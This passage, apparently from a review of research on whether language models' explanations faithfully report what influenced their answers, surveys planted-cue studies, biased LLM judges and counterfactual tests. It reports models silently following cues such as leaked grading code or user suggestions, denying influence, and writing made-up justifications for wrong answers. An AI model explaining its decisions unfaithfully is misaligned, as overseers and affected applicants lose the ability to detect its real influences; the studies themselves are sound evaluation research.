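Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, looked for a similar distinction inside the model. They held the written reasoning fixed and compared a cue with a control matched to the wording of the target answer. Their measure of the cue's internal influence correlated with changes in the model's score for that answer, and the correlation also held for mathematics and health questions. But the causal test they had set in advance required a positive average effect, and it failed. An analysis they devised after seeing the data predicted the direction of the effect in 73 of 82 cases, but it still needs to be tested on new data.

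In the last test, the experimenter deletes the echo, the sentence about proven reliability, after the model has written its reasoning but before it answers. The model then answers from the remaining reasoning. If it chooses Arden less often, and removing another sentence of similar length has less effect, that would show that the echo made the model more likely to choose Arden.

None of these tests shows whether the cue deserved its influence, but an experimenter can test this by changing the cue's source. A remark from Arden's own brochure should count for less than one from an independent customer. In the medical study, GPT-5.4 shifted towards a suggested answer by 71 points when the suggestion cited an authority such as a clinical guideline, by 53 when it gave no source, and by only 4 when it came from the patient. These groups contained different questions, so the comparison isn't exact,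 but the gap is very large. It suggests that the model treated the suggestion partly as evidence and gave less weight to a source with little expertise. The suggestion was false, but it is sensible for a doctor to follow a guideline, and the model couldn't look it up.

### Labels that change the explanation but not the verdict

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied language models as judges of other systems' writing, a common and inexpensive way to evaluate text. For each of 1,000 pairs of summaries, each judge chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained why. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, written by the same language model. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92. A judge that consistently preferred one side would therefore be responding to something other than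 quality.

That something could be a label. In the Blind condition, the judge saw no labels. In Truth, labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that builds summaries from sentences in the source. Flip swapped the labels. Placebo attached a credible-looking badge that contained no useful information. In Reveal-After, the judge decided with the swapped labels, then saw the original ones and decided again. One language model wrote both of the matched summaries, so neither arrangement of labels was true for them.

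The researchers tried three ways of prompting. The plain judge gave a verdict and two to four sentences of explanation. A structured judge did the same after instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third protocol, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, has several steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four headings, quoting the passages that support each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
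2. The protocol locks the notes so that the judge can't edit them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 under each heading, using only the locked notes.
4. The scores add up to a verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

Here are the results for the plain judge and the evidence-locking one, as ranges across five models.

| Condition | Plain judge | Evidence-locking judge |
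|---|---|---|
| Blind | chose summary 1 in 46–55% of pairs | called a tie in 82–94% |
| Truth | chose summary 1 in 75–100% | called a tie in 83–93% |
| Flip | chose summary 1 in 75–100% | called a tie in 82–92% |
| Placebo | chose summary 1 in 23–100% | called a tie in 82–93% |
| Reveal-After | changed 76–85% of verdicts | changed 5–22% of verdicts |

To see whether labels affect explanations directly, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted the embedding similarity of the two explanations, cos *θ*, into a distance:

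*d* = (1 − cos *θ*) / 2

The distance is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions. They report average distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that judges substantially rewrote their explanations even when the verdict stayed the same.

This fits the idea that a cue can change an explanation's wording without first changing the choice. The plain judge's output format also puts the verdict first, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. But a distance of 0.75 is hard to believe. It implies a cosine of −0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should have similar embeddings. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

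The evidence that explanations moved towards the labels is weaker still. The researchers checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or to its opposite. Even for Mistral 7B, the most susceptible judge, only about 43% were closer to the favoured label, and for three of the five judges the figure was 10% or less. We can't tell whether the labels raised these percentages without the same figures for explanations written under Blind.

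Changing the style of one summary gave clearer results. Padding it with redundant text shifted the plain judge's verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of explanations reflected the theme of the cue, for instance by treating length as detail. A more confident tone had about the same effect on verdicts and was reflected in 48% to 67% of explanations. As in the supplier example, far more explanations reflected the cue than the shift in verdicts could account for. The structured judge did worse than the plain one on both measures. Its published prompt still asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the four headings may have given it more ways to justify a verdict it had already given. With evidence locking, verdicts shifted by at most 2 percentage points, and 15% to 26% of explanations reflected the cue.

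A judge that followed the labels should have moved towards summary 2 when the labels were swapped. All five plain judges instead moved towards summary 1, much as they had under the original labels. They moved a lot, but the direction depended little on which summary the labels favoured. The study's main score counts only movement towards the favoured label, so it comes out near zero here and looks like resistance. The judges may prefer whichever summary is called number 1 once there are labels of any kind. Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order of presentation, which should guard against that, but their counts are hard to explain otherwise, and some of their tables contradict each other.

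Mistral 7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs with the swapped labels, and also in all 1,000 when it saw the original labels from the start. But when it saw the swapped labels first and the original labels afterwards, it changed 76% of its verdicts. If these figures describe the same pairs, the content of the original labels can't explain the changes, because the model always chose summary 1 when it saw only those labels. The second request may have prompted the changes by implying that the first answer was wrong. Asking the model again without revealing the original labels would have tested this.

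Evidence locking looks more stable, but part of its advantage may come from ties. The evidence-locking judge called a tie on more than 80% of pairs. A tie was usually the right answer for such similar summaries, and the judge may have had less reason to revise a tie than a preference. The plain judge never called a tie, although its instructions allowed it to. The evidence-locking judge could also see the labels while it wrote its notes, so the labels could bias the notes, and locking would then preserve that bias.

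All five judges were small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), tested on a single task. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals and no repeated runs with different random seeds. The gap between 5–22% and 76–85% is too wide to be sampling noise over 1,000 pairs, but it's unclear whether it would hold for larger models or for decisions where a tie isn't available.

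### Making the chosen option sound better

An explanation can favour the chosen option without copying anything. In psychology, choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to remember or describe an option more favourably once they have picked it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 language models for this bias.

One copy of each model chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second copy was told the decision and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o then rated each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or close to neutrally, and all 19 described the rejected candidate's unfavourably. In the supplier example, the fact that Birch is a family firm might be interpreted as "personal service"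 if Birch is chosen and "limited capacity" if it is rejected.

This is close to the test that fixes the answer, but the researchers only shuffled the traits between candidates at random and let the model make the choice. A model that reads "works quietly" as a sign of concentration might pick the candidate for that reason and then describe the trait just as favourably. The description would then reveal part of the basis for the choice. Assigning the decision by coin toss would have separated this possibility from the alternative, that the model describes the trait favourably because it has already picked the candidate.

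A smaller experiment avoids some of this difficulty. Zhuang and colleagues changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the second copy's instructions. The average rating rose from 2.3 to 3.5 for the chosen candidate's traits and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected candidate's, widening the gap from 3.9 points to 5.8. This change can't have altered why the first copy made its choice, so telling the second copy that the choice was its own seems to have affected the explanation directly.

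Zhuang and colleagues also gave the task to 284 people, most with a degree or studying for one, who averaged 2.11 for the option they chose and −2.17 for the other. Many of the models showed a smaller gap. The models are from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and larger ones tended to show less bias in a related memory task, so current models may differ. The study didn't measure echoes, but its results suggest why an explanation written after the answer would reuse a favourable remark. If a model turns neutral facts into praise for the option it picked, a remark that already praises that option should be even easier to use.

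### When misleading evidence and suggestions take hold

Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether, in models that reason before answering, the cue influences the answer through the reasoning. They kept the reasoning and removed the cue, the reverse of deleting the echo. They collected 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had reached the favoured wrong option without mentioning the cue, half from questions with a fabricated claim and half from questions with a suggested answer. They used only questions where the cue raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 20 points.

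They cut each chain of thought after every fourth sentence, pasted the beginning onto the same question without the cue, and let the model finish it 30 times. This gives a curve:

*s*(*i*) = P(favoured option | question without cue, first *i* sentences)

The cue is no longer in the model's input, so any rise in *s* must come from the pasted sentences. The typical curve reached 50% at 0.35 of the reasoning's length with a fabricated claim and at 0.72 with a suggested answer. Over the whole chain of thought, the probability of the favoured option averaged 0.56 for fabricated claims and 0.24 for suggestions.

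So fabricated evidence seems to affect how the model reasons about the case from early on, while a suggestion has much of its effect near the conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad add that they had no comparable chains of thought from runs without a cue. The model may normally commit to an answer late, in which case part of the late rise under suggestions would occur without them.

They also took 40 chains of thought in which the model had resisted the cue and pasted them onto questions that still contained the cue. The probability of the favoured option fell to 50% earlier for fabricated claims (0.29 of the way through) than for suggestions (0.55). The ordering is the same, but the difference is only just significant (*p* = 0.046).

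These results show that written reasoning can push the answer towards the option a cue favours without repeating the cue. The experiment used only chains of thought that didn't mention the cue, so it can't show whether an echo influences the answer more than the text around it. The evidence is also limited to forty chains from one small model.

The echo is also generally easier to find in a model's chain of thought than in its visible response. Across the models whose reasoning was available, 2% to 19% of chains of thought failed to mention the cue, compared with 10% to 93% of visible responses across all three models. A second model that read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, with advice on what to look for, flagged 78% of the answers that had followed a cue and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. When it read visible responses instead, it flagged at most 32% of the cue-following answers from any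 model. The researchers wrote the advice after studying the same data, so these rates may be optimistic.

### Influence with nothing to echo

Some influences contain no wording that an explanation could use. Blandfort and colleagues added meaningless text to questions about whom to save, either a string of random characters before or after the question or the false sum "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111". They tested three models, with reasoning switched on, using choices between young and old, male and female, and poor and rich.

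DeepSeek V3.2 showed no significant change. Llama 3.3 70B shifted its choices between poor and rich under all three kinds of nonsense, and its choices between men and women when the random characters came first. GPT-5.2 changed only on wealth, where its preference for saving the poor fell by about 5 percentage points with random characters at the end and about 11 with the false sum. Of 54 comparisons, 11 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Most shifts occurred where the model already had a strong preference, and Blandfort and colleagues suggest that such preferences may be more sensitive to noise.

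The analysis of the models' reasoning covers only the cues that favour a group, so it doesn't show what the models wrote after reading nonsense. For the cues it covers, the reasoning didn't reliably show how much a cue changed the model's choices. The effect tended to be larger when a model reasoned that it would go along with the cue, and the median effect was zero when it argued against the cue. But some choices shifted strongly even though the reasoning never mentioned the cue. Each comparison uses about eight runs per condition, so some of the large shifts will be due to chance.

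Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, this time without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of 5,200 runs from conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the models identified the cue but denied that it affected their choice. Many of those denials could be right about the individual run, but they are still wrong about what influenced the probability of the choice.

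The false sum also raised the share of wealth choices in which GPT-5.2 saved the larger group, from about 80% to 93%. Perhaps the numbers drew attention to counting, though nobody has tested that. A natural explanation for such a choice would be "This option saves more people", which wouldn't mention the sum.

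## Influences that explanations leave out

To find out how often explanations omit an influence, researchers usually plant one. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again in a new session, with a cue that favours a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer moves to the favoured option.
4. Count the explanations in those cases that acknowledge the cue.

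In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or giving the answers to worked examples a positional pattern. These biases changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to this paper.

The fourth step is harder than it sounds because an explanation can echo the remark without acknowledging its influence. "Arden has proven reliability" repeats the remark's content, and "The brief praises Arden's reliability" describes the brief, but neither connects the remark to the choice. A search for words from the cue would count both sentences as acknowledgments.

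The third step has a problem too, because models sometimes change their answers between runs for no particular reason. Moves to the other options give an idea of how often this happens. Let *n* be the number of options, *p* the share of questions where the answer moves to the favoured option, and *q* the share where it moves to any other. If random changes are equally likely to land on each option, the cue accounts for this fraction of the moves to the favoured one:

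*α* = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) *p*)

With four options, *p* = 20% and *q* = 4%, *α* is 0.9. If 45% of the explanations acknowledge the cue, the corrected rate is 0.45/0.9, or 50%. The assumption about random changes fails when the cue is correct, because a model that retries a question it got wrong often finds the right answer without using the cue.

### Six ways to plant a cue

The best-known use of the test is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of cue.

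| Cue | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A user or a professor suggests an answer |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, written by the researchers, gives an answer |
| Visual pattern | A symbol marks the right option in a series of solved examples, then the favoured option in the question |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list an answer |
| Grader | Code that appears to score the question contains an answer |
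| Unauthorised access | A message announces that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, and gives an answer |

Averaged over the six cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. Anthropic reports 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on the group of cues that included unauthorised access.

The chains of thought that left the cue out were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers can't explain the omissions. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since the chains of thought also tended to mention the cue less often on difficult questions, which usually take more reasoning.

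Whether a model acknowledges a cue also seems to depend on whether the cue is right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful cues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a model can justify a correct answer without mentioning the cue, but has no other reason to give for a wrong one.

### Thinking text and visible answers

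Young used 498 questions to test the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. When language models judged the full transcripts, the rate at which the tested models acknowledged the cues ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Young also searched for words related to each cue, separately in the thinking text (the chain of thought) and in the answer that a user sees. They appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts and 28.6% of the answers. A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorted 10,506 cases by where the words appeared:

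| | In the answer | Not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the thinking text | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Not in the thinking text | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Models differed widely in how often they used words related to the cue only in their thinking text. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used none of these words in 819 answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best score for acknowledgement in the full transcripts, but in 92.5% of its cases the words appeared only in the thinking text, so someone who saw only its answers would learn almost nothing about the cues.

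A keyword is weak evidence of acknowledgement, though, because the lists include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a science question for unrelated reasons. The thinking texts also typically run to thousands of tokens, which gives these words more chances to appear. If one of them had a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing at each token, it would appear in 45% of 3,000-token thinking texts but only 4% of 200-token answers. Length therefore probably explains some of the gap between thinking texts and answers.

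A model may mention a cue without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. When models followed the sycophancy cue, a keyword search found a word such as "professor" in 97.6% of cases, but the judge that read the full transcripts found acknowledgement in only 53.9%. For the consistency cue, the figures were about 83% and 35.5%. Young notes that the keyword search and the judge are different instruments, so the gap may reflect errors by either. The gap would also arise if models often mention the professor's suggestion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds.

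Judges don't agree with each other either. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy cues, one pair of methods had a kappa of 0.06, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A figure like 39% for R1 therefore depends on the judge as well as the model.

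The follow-up also counts a case as influenced whenever the model chose the wrong option that the cue favoured. This includes questions where the model would have made the same mistake without the cue, and in those cases the explanation may be right to leave the cue out.

*Lie to Me* describes the models as suppressing in their answers what they had recognised in their thinking, but the counts don't establish that. An answer is usually a short case for a conclusion, and a model could drop the cue for the same reason it drops most of its other working. In the follow-up, Young hypothesises that the gap is a by-product of training. If rewards depend only on whether the final answer is correct, a model may learn to leave suspicious-looking material out of the answer while keeping it in the thinking text, where it is useful.

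### Judges that don't mention the labels

Labels changed judges' verdicts in Tapwal and colleagues' experiments, but often not in the direction the labels favoured. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) got clearer results by labelling both texts and then swapping the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Some labels gave a source (human, expert, language model or unknown), and others gave a date (1950 or 2025).

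On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a difference of 30 points. For Gemini, the difference was 16 points. When one answer was labelled as an expert's and the other as unknown, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

A shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed when the dates did. Complete explanations would have mentioned the date in at least that many cases under each arrangement, so a count of zero is a serious omission. A count of zero is much less informative for Gemini's verdicts on stories, where the shift was only 4 points. Even if exactly four verdicts changed, all in the same direction, a result that one-sided would have a 1 in 8 chance of occurring if the dates had no consistent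 effect.

The instructions may partly explain the omissions. They told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, pick the better response and then briefly explain why it was better. The explanation came after the verdict, and "because it is newer" would have been a strange reason to give. That doesn't make the explanations more faithful, but a prompt that asked for every influence on the verdict might have produced a different count.

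*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with six judges, found two exceptions. On the everyday questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, Gemma mentioned the date in 0% of its explanations and Qwen in 5%, although their verdicts shifted nearly as much, by 31 and 29 points. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date in its explanations for stories, but its verdicts on them shifted by 71 points.

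The type of text may explain the difference. A more recent answer to a factual question may well contain better information, so its date is a good reason to prefer it, but a 2025 date is not a good reason to prefer a story. If these judges mention a cue mainly when it helps justify their choice, their explanations will be least faithful when the cue that influenced them is hardest to defend.

### Contradictory answers to the same question

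Planted cues are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from anything in an ordinary prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions without planting cues. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with each question in a separate session. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

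Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. Its explanation was that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs, with the explanation that the comparison means little for places on different continents. Each explanation might seem plausible on its own, but no consistent rule produces both.

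The researchers used 4,834 pairs and ran each question ten times per model. They called a pair unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions making the same kind of comparison, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

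By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. When the researchers ran more samples for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well here but left out three-quarters of the planted cues. These results are compatible because the two percentages have different denominators. The 0.04% is a share of all pairs, and it is low mainly because a lean towards yes or no hardly ever decided the model's answer. The planted-cue figure is a share of the cases where the cue had changed the answer. A model can therefore do well on the first measure and still rarely mention an influence when there is one.

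Arcuschin and colleagues also consider that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the models' internal states already contained some information about the lean before the reasoning began. If the recall explanation is right, the written reasoning did help produce the answer, but it is still incomplete because it never mentions that the order of two names changed the outcome.

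### Searching for unmentioned biases

The paired questions reveal only one kind of influence. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues built an automated search for others and applied it to seven models that made decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. The search works like this:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests concepts that might affect the decision, such as religion or fluency in Spanish.
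2. For each concept, it writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes or weakens it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The search drops a concept if the reasoning cites it as a justification in more than 30% of the pairs where the two decisions differ.
5. A statistical test checks whether the differing decisions favour one version more often than chance would, with a correction for the number of concepts.

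The fourth step distinguishes repeating a detail from citing it as a reason. Repeating that an applicant belongs to a religious group does not count as citing religion, but writing that religion was "not a factor" does, even though it denies the influence. The search may therefore miss biases that a model regularly mentions and denies.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured Black applicants, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points in each case, and they usually gave neither as a reason. The search also found influences nobody had specified in advance. For instance, QwQ-32B was 4 percentage points more likely to invite applicants with better Spanish. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, and some of these effects could be legitimate.

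A model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its decision. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one because of the applicant's debt relative to income, but approved the other, arguing that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 points, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions.

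That 12.4% makes the omission look worse than it is. The size of the effect and its p-value imply that the decisions differed in about 350 pairs, with roughly 220 favouring the minority-religion applicant and 130 favouring the other applicant. If religion decided only the surplus of about 90, a model that cited religion exactly when it made the difference would cite it in about 26% of the 350 pairs. The search would still have labelled the bias unmentioned, because 26% is below the 30% cut-off. The true share could be higher if religion also caused some of the decisions against minority-religion applicants.

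### Why the planted-cue test has lost force

Planted cues can test whether a model's explanations are faithful only if the model uses the cues. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, one of the reports Anthropic publishes on each major model, included studies of how faithful the model's extended thinking was. The card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model used planted cues much less often, which made the test less informative. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness left for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the earlier tests depended on misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw.

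Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models, including Fable 5, still follow planted cues, though less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. A wrong suggestion from the user now has almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but leaked grading code still has a substantial effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong cues at least as often as the Claude models and rarely mention the cues.

Even so, a test with few influenced cases is a poor measuring instrument. Suppose a model moves to the favoured option on 2% of 500 questions. That leaves ten explanations to check, and if five of them acknowledge the cue, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%. If another 2% of answers move to one of the two remaining options, the correction above gives

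*α* = 1 − 0.02 / (2 × 0.02) = 0.5

so half of the ten moves were probably accidental. A model that acknowledged every real influence would then score only 50% before correction.

The text that the test is supposed to check has also become harder to see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains that a smaller model summarises chains of thought beyond a certain length, though most appear in full. Several newer models show users only a summary. If the summary doesn't mention a cue, we can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

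Later system cards rely on different evidence. Anthropic writes in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model's verbalised reasoning is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This compares what the model wrote with what it then did, so it could miss an influence that affected both. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring unverbalised evaluation awareness (signs that a model has recognised a test without writing so) and on inhibiting the internal representations associated with it. Inhibiting a representation and watching for a change in behaviour is a counterfactual test that changes something inside the model. It doesn't require a planted cue, but researchers have to know which representation to look for.

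### When an omission misleads

One objection to research on planted cues is that it exaggerates the problem of unmentioned influences by treating every one as a failure. People often leave influences out of their explanations. A doctor explaining a diagnosis may not mention that a colleague's remark first brought the disease to mind, and the patient loses nothing if the symptoms and test results support the diagnosis.

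*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an explanation that omits a cue may only be incomplete. It also reports that allowing models to generate more text raised the rate of mentions to as much as 90% in some settings, which suggests that some omissions are due to lack of space. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also left the cue out of long chains of thought, so space can't be the whole explanation.

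The way models work also supports the objection. A cue can affect the answer without passing through the written reasoning, so a model that follows the cue but doesn't mention it need not have anything like an intention to hide it.

The omission is sometimes harmless. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* gives an example in which a model was asked whether a coin could be transported along a sea of mercury. The model first said no, then said yes after reading a professor's suggestion, which it didn't mention. Yes is the better answer because ordinary coins are made of metals less dense than mercury, so they float on it. A reader can check that argument without knowing about the professor.

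The loan applicant's case is different. "Too much debt" and "creditworthy despite the debt" are both defensible readings of the same finances, so checking the argument doesn't reveal that religion affected which one the model gave. The reader has to rely on the explanation to find out what decided the answer. When the evidence would support either decision, a small influence can change the outcome, and the model can give a plausible argument for either one.

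Some of the missing influences are large. In another part of the Anthropic study, researchers trained a model on questions with cues to wrong answers and rewarded it for choosing those answers. The model learned to follow the cues more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios, less than 2% of its chains of thought disclosed this. They often contained made-up arguments for the wrong answer instead. An effect that is minor for one person can also matter a great deal across a population. A difference of 3.7 percentage points in loan approval rates means 370 approvals per 10,000 applications.

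It is also hard to call an influence unconscious when the model has written about it. In more than half of Young's cases, words related to the cue appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer. Some of those matches will be accidental. In the other cases, the model had already written down the relevant information when it wrote the answer. Whether a model can identify an influence when asked is a separate question.

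We can tolerate omissions in people's explanations partly because we have never relied on those explanations alone to detect influences such as discrimination. Someone who suspected an employer of discrimination would look at how it treated similar applicants rather than rely on its rejection letters, however sincere they were.

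## Testing an explanation by changing the input

Tests with planted cues can detect only the influences that researchers think to plant. A more general test is to change an ordinary part of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the new content.

### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version of this test. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one case, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the second sentence became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction"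 and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

The researchers used two methods to choose which words to insert. In the first, they put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. In the second, they trained another language model to fill gaps in the input with words that fitted a different answer. With each method, they tried four insertions in each of four positions. They tested four ways of setting up the model being tested, and the table shows the setup with the most failures on each task.

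| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Of those, explanation left it out | Failures as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| Common-sense questions | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Spotting which sentence defies common sense | 62% | 84% | 52% |

The last column does not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful, because each input was tested with up to 32 insertions, any of which could change the answer and go unmentioned. Atanasova and colleagues note that more attempts could find more failures. They also used small models that they had trained on explanations written by people.

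### An explanation that cannot fail

A model that explains every answer by copying out the whole input will always pass this test, even if it chooses its answers at random, because its explanation will contain "blue" and any other inserted word. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) pointed out this flaw in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. A model that copies freely gets a good score even if its explanations give no clue to which words mattered.

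The test also doesn't measure how much the probabilities change. A word counts as influential if it raises an option from 49% to 51%, because that changes which option is most likely, but it may not count if it raises an option from 1% to 49%.

### Correlating influence with mention

To fix both problems, Siegel and colleagues measure how far each inserted word shifts the answer probabilities, then check whether explanations mention the words with larger effects more often. They measure the shift by the total variation distance. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of the answers before and after the insertion:

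TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and the distance lies between 0 (no change) and 1. With two options, the distance equals the size of the change in either option's probability. When the remark raised the probability of Arden from 50% to 70%, the distance was ½ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20.

In one example, Llama 2 70B was given a description of four horses pulling a carriage and had to judge the sentence "The horses are scrawny." It gave "neutral" a probability of 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" changed these to 4.9% and 94.4%, a distance of 0.70. The model's explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is odd, but the explanation names the word that changed the answer.

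The correlational counterfactual test takes many such insertions and calculates the correlation between distance and mention. Here is an invented example with five inserted words:

| Distance | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation mention the word? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The three words that the explanations mention have an average distance of 0.35, and the other two have an average of 0.06. Because mention is a yes-or-no variable, the usual correlation coefficient reduces to the gap between these averages, divided by the standard deviation of all five distances (0.228) and multiplied by a factor for the size of the two groups:

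*r* = (0.35 − 0.06) / 0.228 × √(3/5 × 2/5) ≈ 0.62

Five words are far too few for a reliable test, because explanations that mentioned three of them at random would do at least this well 20% of the time.

If the explanations mentioned all five words, there would be no unmentioned words for comparison and the correlation would be undefined, so copying everything would no longer produce a good score. If they mentioned words regardless of the words' effects, the correlation would be close to zero in a large sample.

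The highest possible score here is 0.95, for an explanation that mentions only the two words with the largest effects. Also mentioning the word with a distance of 0.10 would lower the score to 0.71, even though that word influenced the answer. So an explanation can score higher by leaving out a word that had a small effect.

Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 2 models, inserting random adjectives and adverbs and using another model to discard the least natural 80%. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered before explaining:

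| Task | Explanations that left out a word that changed the answer | Correlation between distance and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 29% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions | 24% | 0.08 |
| Spotting which sentence defies common sense | 70% | 0.17 |

Explanations for the common-sense questions scored best on the insertion test and worst on the correlation. They tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

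### Long explanations and larger models

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 75 models from 13 families. They found that scores based only on whether the top answer changed, ignoring the size of each shift in probability, accounted for 92% of the variation in the original scores. The test can therefore be used on commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

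They also found a new problem, which is that random words seldom change an answer. On one task, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. Let *h* be the share of influential words that explanations mention, *f* the share of uninfluential words they mention, and *k* the number of influential words divided by the number of uninfluential ones. The yes-or-no version of the correlation is then:

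*φ* = √*k* (*h* − *f*) / √[(*kh* + *f*)(*k*(1 − *h*) + 1 − *f*)]

When *k* is tiny, *f* dominates the first bracket, and the formula penalizes mentioning uninfluential words far more than leaving out influential ones. The next table gives invented figures for a model that writes both short and long explanations.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned (*h*) | 40% | 90% |
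| Uninfluential words mentioned (*f*) | 5% | 30% |
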